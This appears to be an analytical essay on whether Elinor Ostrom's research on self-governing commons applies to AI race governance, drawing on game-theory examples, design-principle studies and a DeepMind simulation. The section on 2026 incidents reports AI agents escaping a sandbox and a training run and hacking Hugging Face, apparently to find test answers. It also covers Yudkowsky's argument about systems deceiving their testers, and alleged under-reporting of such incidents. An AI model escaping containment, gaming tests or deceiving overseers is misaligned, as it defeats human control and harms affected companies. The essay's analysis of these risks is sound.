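Alexander and his readers were interested in how people keep order without much help from a central authority. In 2017 he reviewed *Seeing Like a State*, in which the political scientist James Scott described governments that ruined forests, farms and cities by imposing simple plans and ignoring what local people knew. That year he also reviewed a draft of *Legal Systems Very Different from Ours* by the economist David Friedman. One of Friedman's cases is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no government to carry out their verdicts. A victim had to enforce a judgment himself or transfer his claim to someone stronger.

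Alexander's next blog, Astral Codex Ten, published a reader's review of *Order Without Law* in 2021. For that book, the law professor Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. They rarely went to court. They kept a rough mental account of what each neighbour owed them and gossiped about anyone who fell too far behind. If that failed, they might threaten that person's animals. These graduated sanctions are much like the ones Ostrom found.

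People who dismissed informal institutions probably wouldn't have read and reviewed these books. But the reviews appeared several years after *Meditations on Moloch*, and the books are not about AI. Somebody can be fascinated by Icelandic law without thinking it would restrain two superpowers. Carlsmith thinks rationalists know how attempts at control have gone wrong, "at least, in the abstract; that is, in some blog posts". He suggests these lessons become harder to see when people picture the world as a contest for power between agents with different goals.

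### Large temptations

These texts contain little evidence of a general distrust of informal institutions. Alexander listed them among the things that keep people out of traps, and Dafoe wrote that international cooperation often begins with norms. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky seems to expect sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps, so Yudkowsky's pessimism is presumably about people as they are now. These writers did doubt, however, that informal institutions could hold when someone stood to gain enormous wealth or power by breaking the rules.

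Ostrom's experiments give some support to this distrust of informal institutions. Groups that relied on promises alone did worse when their members could take more from the shared resource.

Writers who thought norms were too weak to govern AI had good reason to read Ostrom. She had spent decades studying when people keep rules they could profit by breaking, and her cases included failures. Her results could have helped these writers show where self-government stops working. Distrust of informal institutions may explain why they expected little from solutions like hers, but it does not explain why they judged the strength of those institutions without using her evidence.

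## Whether an AI race is a commons problem

Early writers on AI risk could reasonably have left Ostrom out if her theory is about a different kind of problem. She studied shared resources that people use up, such as fish and groundwater. AI developers compete for computing power, but these writers worried about disasters, and it is less obvious what shared resource a dangerous race uses up.

The answer depends on what we think the developers share. There are at least three possibilities, and economists would classify each as a different type of good:

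| What is at stake | Hard to keep people out? | Used up by use? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from an AI disaster | Yes | No | Public good |
| The public's tolerance of risky AI | Yes | Yes | Common-pool resource |
| The rewards of finishing first | No | Yes | Private good |

### Safety as a public good

Long before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote a 2002 article on existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He called reducing these risks a global public good, which markets may therefore undersupply. A developer that prevents a disaster also protects rivals who did nothing to help, and protecting them doesn't reduce anyone else's protection. A writer who starts from this description would naturally turn to research on public goods before research on shared resources such as fisheries.

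LessWrong users later debated whether existential risks are tragedies of the commons. One commenter said that the usual remedy for an overused pasture is to keep people off it, which makes no sense for safety. The commenter thought reducing risk was more like building a lighthouse. Ships don't use up the light, and the hard part is deciding how much to spend, because nobody pays a price that shows how much they value it.

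Another commenter noticed that someone who works alone to prevent the end of the world may still gain, because they survive if they succeed, whereas Hardin's herder loses out if he holds back alone. Someone replied that one person's effort is unlikely to make the difference, so people who sacrifice a lot will, on average, lose more than they gain, and people will do less than would be best for everyone.

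Both commenters can be right, depending on how much developers give up by being careful. Suppose five developers each build a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that kills everyone if it is careless, or a 1 per cent chance if it is careful. If all five are careless, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If one becomes careful while the others stay careless, the chance falls to 35 per cent, so that developer has cut its own risk by about 6 percentage points. If the other four are already careful, the fifth developer's care cuts the chance from 13.5 to 4.9 per cent, or by nearly 9 points.

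Now measure the cost of care in the same units, as the cut in the chance of disaster that would just make it worthwhile to a developer that thinks only of itself:

| Cost of care | What a selfish developer does | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | It is careful even if nobody else is | No conflict |
| 7 points | It is careful only if at least two others are | Stag hunt |
| 20 points | It is careless whatever the others do | Prisoner's dilemma |

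If being careful set each developer back 20 points, all five would still be better off if everyone were careful, because together they would cut the chance of disaster by 36 points. A real developer probably faces all three situations at once. A week of extra testing may be worth doing even if no other developer does it, while a year's delay may be more than any developer would accept without an agreement.

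A different objection on LessWrong was that people disagree about which existential risks are real. Herders who agree that the pasture is dying can vote to fine anyone who overgrazes, but people won't vote to punish behaviour they consider harmless. Another user replied that such disagreements partly reflect people's interests, since smokers and tobacco workers were less likely than others to believe that smoking was dangerous.

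Ostrom's theory allows for this difficulty. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) treats a lack of common understanding as one of the things that make self-government harder. The pumpers in the Raymond Basin settled only after a state agency had measured the water. AI developers have no comparable measurement of how close they are to a disaster.

### Public tolerance as a common-pool resource

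One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested treating risky behaviour as the shared resource. If society will accept only a certain total amount of risk, a developer that takes a large risk leaves less for other developers to take.

The public's patience fits the usual definition of a common-pool resource, since it is difficult to keep a careless developer from drawing on it, and what one developer uses is no longer available to others. Such a resource doesn't have to be natural or local. Ostrom and colleagues counted the atmosphere and the World Wide Web as examples.

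American nuclear power companies had to protect a shared resource, the public's acceptance of nuclear power. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A second accident at any company's plant could have turned the public against all of them, so each had a reason to care how its competitors ran their reactors.

However, the public's tolerance is a poor measure of danger. A developer that hides an accident preserves that tolerance without making the system any safer, whereas a fisher who hides part of his catch still leaves fewer fish in the sea. An industry could therefore manage this commons very well for its own members while making everyone else less safe.

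### A contest for a prize

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, only one team can finish first, and the winner may be able to keep the rewards from everyone else. Such a prize is a private good, so there is no shared resource to conserve. If this description is accurate, Dafoe was right to start with research on patent races and arms races, which is more relevant than research on shared pastures.

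But a contest and a commons can exist together. For decades, limits on the total catch protected north Pacific halibut, but anyone could fish for them. Ostrom and colleagues described how crews competed to catch a large share before others did, which wasted money, endangered the crews and lowered the quality of the fish. Regulators later introduced tradable individual quotas, which gave their owners much less reason to hurry because each owner's share was guaranteed.

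The equivalent for AI would be an agreement to share the benefits no matter who finishes first. One LessWrong user similarly argued that AI "done right" would produce enough for everyone, and that its builder would have no real advantage. In the race model, a sharing agreement would lower the enmity between teams. But it would do little to satisfy a government that wants power over its rivals, because governments can't all have power over each other.

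Ostrom's findings may also be useful for problems other than common-pool resources, because she and her colleagues reported that communication, sanctions and new rules also help people provide public goods. The prize for winning an AI race is the hardest of the three to fit into her theory.

### The principles in 77 cases

Even if an AI race is partly a commons problem, Ostrom's design principles may not help with it. The best evidence on the principles comes from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which scored 91 studies published after Ostrom's book by how far each supported the principles. The average score was 3.73 on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

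They also coded 77 cases from these studies, most of them about forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For each case, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over a long period and which principles were present. They divided three of the principles in two, which gives eleven features:

| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
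| Clear boundary around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundary around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
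| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts the users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organisations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The totals differ because many cases lacked clear information about some features. Communities with any one of the eleven features succeeded more often than those without it. The evidence was weakest for nested organisations, where the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

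These figures don't prove that the features caused the success. One study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already in trouble. All three reviewers also worked at Ostrom's university, and she commented on their manuscript. They tried to limit bias by following the original researchers' conclusions over their own impressions when the two differed. When two reviewers scored a study differently, they used the lower score.

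Nine abstract papers were the most critical of Ostrom, averaging 2.33. The case studies, statistical studies and syntheses averaged between 3.50 and 4.04. Researchers who looked at evidence were more favourable to Ostrom than those who argued mainly from theory.

But Cox and colleagues did not test large systems. They thought proportional costs and benefits, conflict resolution, nested organisations and participation in making rules might plausibly work at higher levels of government. They left open whether the principles as a whole would work there.

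### How AI developers compare

AI developers could meet some of the principles fairly easily. Building the most powerful systems takes so much money and computing power that only a few companies and states can do it. They know who their main rivals are, and people who can identify each other are more likely to build trust and reputations. They are also few enough that all of them could take part in making rules.

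A boundary around the users would have drawbacks, however. Ostrom and colleagues noted that rights to emit carbon typically go to long-time emitters, while latecomers may have to pay a very high price or stay out. Today's leading AI developers might similarly write rules that protect them from new competitors. If they failed to keep newcomers out, they might abandon their own restraint, as established users of a resource sometimes do when outsiders arrive, and join the race to use it up.

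It is also hard to say who should help make the rules. In a fishing village, most of the people who lose from overfishing are fishers, but most of the people an AI disaster would harm have never built an AI system. A committee of developers could satisfy the principle as Ostrom wrote it and still leave out nearly everybody at risk.

Monitoring would be much harder in an AI race than in a fishery. The fishers at Alanya could watch each other, but a visitor to a data centre can't tell by looking whether the engineers are being careful. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors, and governments want to keep military work from enemies. The principle that monitors should be users or answer to them had the most one-sided results in the review, but it may even be dangerous here, because inspectors who answer only to AI developers might protect the developers from the public.

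Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, found the same difficulty with pollution and other global problems. The largest users of a resource can best measure how much they take, but they have an incentive to underreport it. Stern therefore wanted monitors who were independent of these users and accountable to everyone affected, though he recognised that such monitors might still depend on the users for money or information.

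Developers could impose some graduated sanctions on each other, starting with a private warning, then publishing the breach, and finally excluding the offender from joint research. Stern thought global publicity could influence even large multinational companies, because their reputations matter to customers and investors. Publicity would probably have less effect on a secret military programme. Companies in the same country could also take their disputes to a court or an arbitrator.

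The remaining difficulty is finding an outside authority that respects the users' own rules. Ostrom's cases give good reasons to want one. At Chiregad in Nepal, farmers had built and run five irrigation systems. Planners replaced them with a single government-owned system, concentrating on modern engineering without studying the farmers' rules. The new canals never delivered water reliably to more than two of the villages, and harvests fell.

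A government has better reasons to overrule AI developers than to overrule the users of a shared resource. It may have to protect people who had no part in making the developers' rules, and it may treat a slowdown agreed among competitors as a cartel. States, by contrast, have no higher authority to recognise or enforce their agreements.

Ostrom's theory can accommodate this need for government. Sarker and Blomquist (2018), in *Addressing misperceptions of Governing the Commons*, argue that people often misread her as an opponent of both the state and private property. Since her theory included the court in the Raymond Basin, it could also include an AI regulator. It would offer less guidance when the competitors are states.

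### From villages to the world

Ostrom had considered the problem of scale well before anyone could have applied her work to *Superintelligence*. Her 1999 article with Burger and others gave six reasons why global commons would be especially hard to govern:

1. Larger numbers of users make it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them.
2. Cultural differences make it harder to find shared interests, and conflicts between rich and poor countries add to the problem.
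3. Global resources affect each other in complicated ways, as biodiversity and the climate do.
4. Faster change makes the lessons of the past less useful.
5. Treaties need each country's consent, so a government can demand special privileges before it joins.
6. There is only one globe, so people can't move elsewhere after a serious mistake.

The first obstacle is less serious for an AI race than for climate change, because billions of people burn fuel, while there are fewer leading AI developers than there were fishers at Alanya. The second obstacle may also be manageable among companies whose engineers have similar training, but it is harder to overcome between rival governments.

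The fourth and fifth are more serious. The fishers at Alanya spent more than a decade working out their rules, and AI could change completely in that time. In the Raymond Basin, a court could impose the agreement on the one company that refused to sign, but nobody can impose an AI treaty on a powerful country that refuses. Ostrom and colleagues also warned that local institutions can rarely cope with the effects of war, which is discouraging if governments see AI as a weapon.

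Stern identified another difference between local and global commons, which may matter more than the number of users. When villagers overgraze their meadow, they bear most of the loss. The companies and countries that do the most damage to a global commons often suffer less from it than people on other continents or in later generations, so they may have little reason to restrain themselves, even if they could easily organise.

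An AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so they have a strong common interest in preventing it, provided they believe it could happen. Fraud, surveillance and lost jobs, however, would mostly harm other people. Self-government among developers may therefore be better suited to preventing extinction than these lesser harms.

Stern still thought that most of the principles could apply to global resources and risky technologies, with changes. He dropped the one about boundaries and was unsure how far rules could fit ecological conditions across a whole planet. He wanted affected people as well as users to have a say in the rules, and higher authorities to give lower ones knowledge and resources as well as permission to act. He also added four principles of his own:

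- Invest in science.
- Combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion.
- Plan for institutions to change as people learn more.
- Use several types of institution together.

Stern's article appeared three years before *Superintelligence*, so AI writers could have found a version of Ostrom's principles already adapted to technological risk. Researchers in other fields missed this line of work too. Stern remarked that most researchers on energy, pollution and climate change assumed a central authority would have to control everyone else, and that these researchers had communicated very little with those who followed Ostrom.

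### Whether large commons are different

In 2010 Ostrom argued for a polycentric approach to climate change. She said people should not simply wait for a global treaty, because cities, companies and households could already cut emissions, often with local benefits such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. They could also learn from each other's experiments.

Some of this carries over to AI. A company that makes its systems more reliable may both please its customers and reduce the chance of a disaster, and others can copy its methods. But the benefit of one developer's efforts depends more on what the others do. If a city emits one tonne less carbon, there is a tonne less in the atmosphere, whatever other cities do. In the example of the five developers, the chance of disaster is still 35 per cent if only one of them is careful.

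Eduardo Araral, who studies public policy, argued in *Ostrom, Hardin and the Commons* (2014) that Ostrom's criticism of Hardin holds for small commons that local people govern, but that Hardin may still be right about national and global ones. If so, AI writers who used Hardin's tragedy of the commons had chosen the better model for their problem, whether or not they knew Ostrom's work.

*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* makes the opposite case, that local and global problems have a similar logical structure despite the difference in size. Users of a village well and governments that share an ocean are both tempted to take too much and let others hold back. The paper also argues that a global system is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. However, a similar structure does not show that governments will cooperate as often as villagers do.

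The treaty to protect the ozone layer gives that argument some support, because governments used it to protect a global commons without a world government. Countries signed it in 1987, when the concentration of ozone-destroying chemicals in the atmosphere was rising quickly. The rise slowed by the early 1990s, and the concentration then appeared to level off.

The ozone treaty also had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, much as a small number of developers build the most powerful AI, but the chemical companies could sell substitutes. A developer that agrees not to build a more powerful system may have nothing comparable to sell, and a government that gives one up may fear that a rival will build it in secret.

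## Stakes that allow no second try

Governments could watch the effects of the ozone treaty for years, and would have had time to strengthen it if it was failing. Several writers on AI risk feared a disaster after which nobody would be left to strengthen anything. If they were right, they had a reason to set Ostrom's research aside even if an AI race is partly a commons problem. The argument has four steps:

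1. People built the institutions Ostrom studied by trial and error.
2. Those institutions tolerate small breaches and punish them lightly.
3. An AI catastrophe would allow no second trial, and a single breach might cause it.
4. Ostrom's cases are therefore poor evidence that similar institutions could prevent an AI catastrophe.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argued for the third step, though neither was writing about Ostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) observed that people have learned to cope with epidemics, earthquakes and accidents like Chernobyl because such things have happened many times. An existential disaster would leave "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people would have to foresee it and pay to prevent it. He added that they could not necessarily rely on institutions and norms that grew out of experience with other risks, which is close to the fourth step.

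In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that people must make AI safe on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone. He thought researchers would work out which ideas were sound if they had a hundred years and as many attempts as they liked. In his view, most of the danger comes from not having those attempts.

He also thought there was a time limit. He wrote that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. An agreement among today's leaders would then only delay the danger, unless it also bound the developers who catch up.

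Yudkowsky's essay appeared after the governance texts that left Ostrom out, so it can't show the thinking behind them. Bostrom's article is better evidence, because he published it sixteen years before Dafoe's agenda and worked at the same institute as Dafoe.

### What a bigger prize does to an agreement

Ostrom's example of two herders can show why the size of the stakes matters. Each earned 10 if both held back, 11 by overgrazing alone, and nothing if both overgrazed. Suppose they face this choice every year, and each holds back until the other overgrazes, then overgrazes every year after that. A herder who overgrazes first gets 11 once and nothing afterwards, while each gets 10 every year if both keep holding back.

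How they compare depends on the weight, *w*, that a herder gives to next year's earnings. If *w* is 0.9, he values 10 next year as much as 9 now. Keeping the agreement is worth 10/(1 − *w*) to him in total, so he keeps it if that is at least 11, or

*w* ≥ (11 − 10) / (11 − 0) ≈ 0.09

Even a herder who cares very little about the future will hold back.

Suppose that overgrazing alone pays 100 instead of 11. The threshold rises to (100 − 10)/(100 − 0), or 0.90. A herder whose *w* is 0.95 will still hold back, because keeping the agreement is worth 200 to him. But if there is also a 20 per cent chance that each year is the last, he multiplies 0.95 by 0.8, which gives 0.76. Keeping the agreement is then worth only about 42, so he takes the 100.

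Ending cooperation forever is a far harsher punishment than the small fines Ostrom found. Suppose instead that the herders forgive each other after one bad year, and that *w* is again 0.95 with no risk of a last year. A lost year then costs the offender 9.5 in present terms. That is enough to deter him from breaking the agreement for a gain of 1, but not for a gain of 90, which would take thirteen lost years to outweigh. So the second step of the argument has some force, since light punishment suits small temptations.

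The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows what winning an AI race would be worth or how many rounds it would have. The example also assumes that the offender survives to collect the prize. With *w* at 0.76, a herder who valued a disaster at zero would hold back if he thought overgrazing had a 59 per cent chance of causing one. If he counted a disaster as a loss of 100, a 30 per cent chance would be enough. Restraint therefore depends on how dangerous the competitors think the technology is, as well as on what they could win.

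Askell and colleagues noted, however, that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to an accident that would cost the rest of the world far more.

### Irreversible losses in Ostrom's cases

The first two steps describe some of Ostrom's cases better than others. The fishers at Alanya worked out their rules by trial and error, but the pumpers in the Raymond Basin reached a settlement based on a measurement, before they had ruined their aquifer.

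The resource users Ostrom studied were not always lenient, as the nightly patrols of the dikes in Shiwa showed. Her principle of graduated sanctions also allows a severe response to a very dangerous breach.

Some of the resource users Ostrom studied could also have done permanent damage, for instance by letting an aquifer compact. Her colleagues Walker and Gardner had studied the complete destruction of a shared resource.

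But none of these losses would have ended everybody's chance to learn. People in one basin could learn from the troubles of the next, and Ostrom could compare institutions that had lasted with ones that had failed. Nobody could make that comparison after a disaster that killed everyone, and she and her colleagues had conceded in 1999 that there is only one globe to experiment with. This is the hardest to overcome of the differences between her cases and the disaster Bostrom feared.

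### How many rounds an AI race has

Competing developers may still get a lot of practice before anyone builds a system that could kill everybody. Askell and colleagues argued that a real race to the bottom on safety would unfold over many interactions, so modeling it as a one-shot game is more likely to overstate the problem's difficulty than to understate it.

They also questioned whether the race has a finishing line. Companies might compete indefinitely to stay ahead of each other, as they do in many industries. If so, no single year would offer a prize worth wrecking the agreement for, and the herders' original threshold of 0.09 would be a better guide than 0.90.

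However, they conceded in a footnote that very rapid progress would make the race more like a one-shot game. Dafoe imagined such a case, in which a leading laboratory concludes that one big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking and military strategy within 6 to 24 months. That would leave competitors little time to learn to trust each other.

In both texts, high stakes are a reason to care more about institutions. Askell and colleagues rejected waiting to see which products cause harm, because some failures might be irreversible. They thought that if progress came in sudden leaps, lawsuits and lost customers would come too late, and that measures taken in advance, such as international oversight and industry self-regulation, might work better.

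Dafoe said that his agenda concentrated on extreme risks. He wrote that building the right institutions, including norms, might be close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. An author who believes this has a strong reason to read research on which institutions last, even if he rejects some of it.

### Breaches and responses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed-off environment got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators traced about 17,600 actions over five days and believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

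The companies survived this failure and had time to react. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, pledged in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Cooperation in a repeated game can begin this way, when one player gives something up and another does the same.

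Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot block what they publish. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing inspectors permanently in large banks.

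OpenAI matched this only in part. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Sydney Von Arx, who runs another AI safety group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the assessments over time.

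In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, but wrote that they did not meet Altman's promise. The agreements may turn out to be an early stage of the gradual opening that Askell and colleagues recommended, but they may also be the least OpenAI thought it could offer.

In October, before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. If employees fear losing their jobs for talking to evaluators, the evaluators will learn less, whatever the written terms allow.

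### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised technical controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

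The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met White House officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

The accord has some of the features Ostrom found in lasting institutions. The companies help write their own rules and agree to be monitored. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word, and no way to settle disputes about whether one has. The public may shame an offender and customers may leave, but neither is likely to stop a company that expects to win something enormous.

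California has tried to impose a penalty from outside. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He wants a court order making the company remove the danger, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI told CBS News that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

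### Whether small failures teach the right lessons

People can only learn from failures they know about. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators there had been more than 80. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta also alleges the company refused to give details of all of them. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not always lead to an attack. But if the claims are true, OpenAI's rivals and regulators had less than half of the record to learn from.

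Even a complete record might be misleading. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that some problems will not appear until AI systems are already dangerous, and that others may return after a first fix seems to have worked. His main example was a system that behaves well because it has learned to deceive its testers, so its record would look clean until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

He accepted that researchers could try to produce such problems early, in weaker systems. But for this to be enough, they would have to predict every problem that matters, produce each one, and find solutions that still worked on much stronger systems. Some of the new evaluators are attempting part of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards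 would catch them.

Bostrom was a little more hopeful about some risks, noting that small meteors help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. But he thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. The escapes of 2026 may be a precedent for AI, but only a modest one, because a system that breaks into a company's servers is still far from being able to kill everyone.

Another escape shows the limits of what small failures can teach. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly got out of a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that a problem can return after a first fix. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before anyone intervened.

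OpenAI can correct a delay like that without understanding why the agent escaped. The same is true when evaluators can't speak to the staff or a company doesn't report incidents. These are organisational failures of the kind that users of a commons also had to correct. The corrections would still be useful when the systems are more powerful, whereas a technical fix that works on today's agents may not work on later ones.

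Good habits can still fail when the temptation grows. A company that reports every small escape and lets in every inspector has shown only that it will hold back when it gives up little by doing so. It might act differently if it believed that one more month of secrecy would put it permanently ahead of everyone else. In the example of the herders, a long history of restraint when the prize is 11 is very weak evidence of how they would act if it were 100.

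The high stakes are therefore a good reason to doubt that institutions like those Ostrom studied could prevent the worst disaster on their own. They are a weaker reason to leave out her research, because the same doubt applies equally to evidence these writers did use. Askell and colleagues' best example of self-regulation was the American nuclear power industry, which set up its institute only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

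## How Ostrom's work entered AI research and governance

Some computer scientists were using Ostrom's work years before the two governance texts left it out. They built groups of software agents, programs that act on their own and often have to share something scarce, such as electricity or network capacity. In 2012 Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis turned her design principles into logical rules for such agents to follow when dividing a shared resource.

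A villager can judge who counts as a neighbour and how bad a breach was, but a program can do so only if somebody has written out what membership means, how members vote and which penalty follows each offence. Ostrom had offered her principles as a cautious description of institutions that lasted. Pitt and his colleagues used them more boldly, as instructions for building new ones.

### An orchard at DeepMind

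In 2017, a year before Dafoe's agenda, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a simulated commons. Their paper, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), relied heavily on Ostrom, who wrote or co-wrote ten of its 38 references, including *Governing the Commons*.

They based the simulation on experiments that Ostrom had run with Marco Janssen and others, in which people steered figures around a screen to collect a resource and earned money for what they collected. In the DeepMind version, the agents pick apples, which are more likely to grow back when more apples are left nearby. The chance that an apple grows back at each step is 10 per cent if there are more than four others nearby, 5 per cent if there are three or four, and 1 per cent if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing grows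 there again until the game restarts.

Each agent learned separately by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour brings a reward. In some of Janssen and Ostrom's experiments, people could pay a fee to fine each other. The DeepMind agents instead had a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Using the beam brought no direct reward and took a little time.

For about 900 rounds, the agents wandered at random and picked whatever apples they met, and plenty grew back. Then they became good at finding apples and stripped the orchard long before each round ended. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as when they had wandered at random. After about 1,500 rounds, the harvest began to recover, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

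It recovered because the agents had learned to use the beam on each other. This left fewer agents in the game to pick apples at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers took the beam away, the agents often used up the apples before the round ended.

The agents removed some of the demand without agreeing on anything, unlike the users of the Raymond Basin, who agreed on shares. The agents' solution also created a new collective-action problem. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did, yet the group did best when seven agents didn't use it.

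In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. That agent took over part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest. This is closer to private ownership, one of Hardin's two remedies, than to self-government. Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent a beam and put walls on the map. Where a walled area had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard it could take most of the apples for a long time. Incomes were more equal where areas were harder to guard.

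Citing Ostrom's book, the researchers acknowledged that people usually solve such problems by bargaining, building consensus and appealing to local officials, none of which their agents could do. They suggested that trial and error might sometimes be enough on its own. Their results support this only if a harvest that depends on constant attacks counts as a solution.

Researchers have continued this line of work. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) cites two articles that Ostrom co-wrote, both of which Perolat and colleagues had also cited.

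### Dafoe before and after 2020

Dafoe's 2018 agenda named neither Hardin nor Ostrom, but he was the lead author of a 2020 paper that cited Ostrom. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a new field of research on how people, machines and organisations can find ways to make all of them better off.

They distinguished this from the problem of making an AI system do what its owner wants, which they called "vertical" because the owner's wishes come first. Cooperative AI would deal mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which several parties' interests all count. The fishers and farmers Ostrom studied faced horizontal problems, so her work was an obvious source for the new field.

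AI researchers had paid little attention to problems of cooperation. Many of their famous successes were in games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Researchers working on such games had little reason to read Ostrom's work on shared resources such as irrigation systems. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort research on interactions between several agents into rough categories. They found that about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations machine learning papers made to this research were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

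In their discussion of institutions, Dafoe and colleagues cited Ostrom's 1998 article for the idea that institutions may first emerge through trial and error and become more formal later. They illustrated this with file-sharing networks, whose users might begin by refusing to share with anyone who doesn't share in return. The network's designers can later build in the same rule by slowing downloads for people who contribute nothing. They also cited her 2000 article on social norms for the observation that people are remarkably good at organising themselves to solve collective-action problems.

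These references are brief, and the paper, which cites hundreds of works, did not go through her design principles or cases. Its two extended examples were self-driving cars and pandemic preparation. But the references show that Dafoe knew of her work by December 2020 at the latest.

Dafoe returned to the AI race in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, written in May 2022. He began with a model in which two rivals keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under the usual assumptions, each will accept a risk equal to about a third of the value it places on the prize. A leader who valued winning as much as avoiding a nuclear war would accept a 33 per cent chance of one. Dafoe thought a real race could be much worse, because leaders may be overconfident, see their own conduct as safer than it is, or care about national honour.

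Dafoe wrote that rivals who want to escape such a race need to agree on which actions are too risky, find ways to check whether others are complying, and impose penalties large enough to matter. Ostrom had studied all three among users of shared resources, but Dafoe took his lessons from nuclear arms control, trade bodies and research on treaties. His chapter cites neither Ostrom nor Hardin.

The chapter cites the 2020 paper in a passage on self-driving cars, but not in its discussion of the race. Dafoe had therefore used Ostrom's work when he wrote about cooperation in general but left it out when he wrote about rival great powers. A handbook chapter has limited space, and he may have thought arms control was a closer comparison. It is still hard to argue that he left her out of his work on the race only because he had never heard of her.

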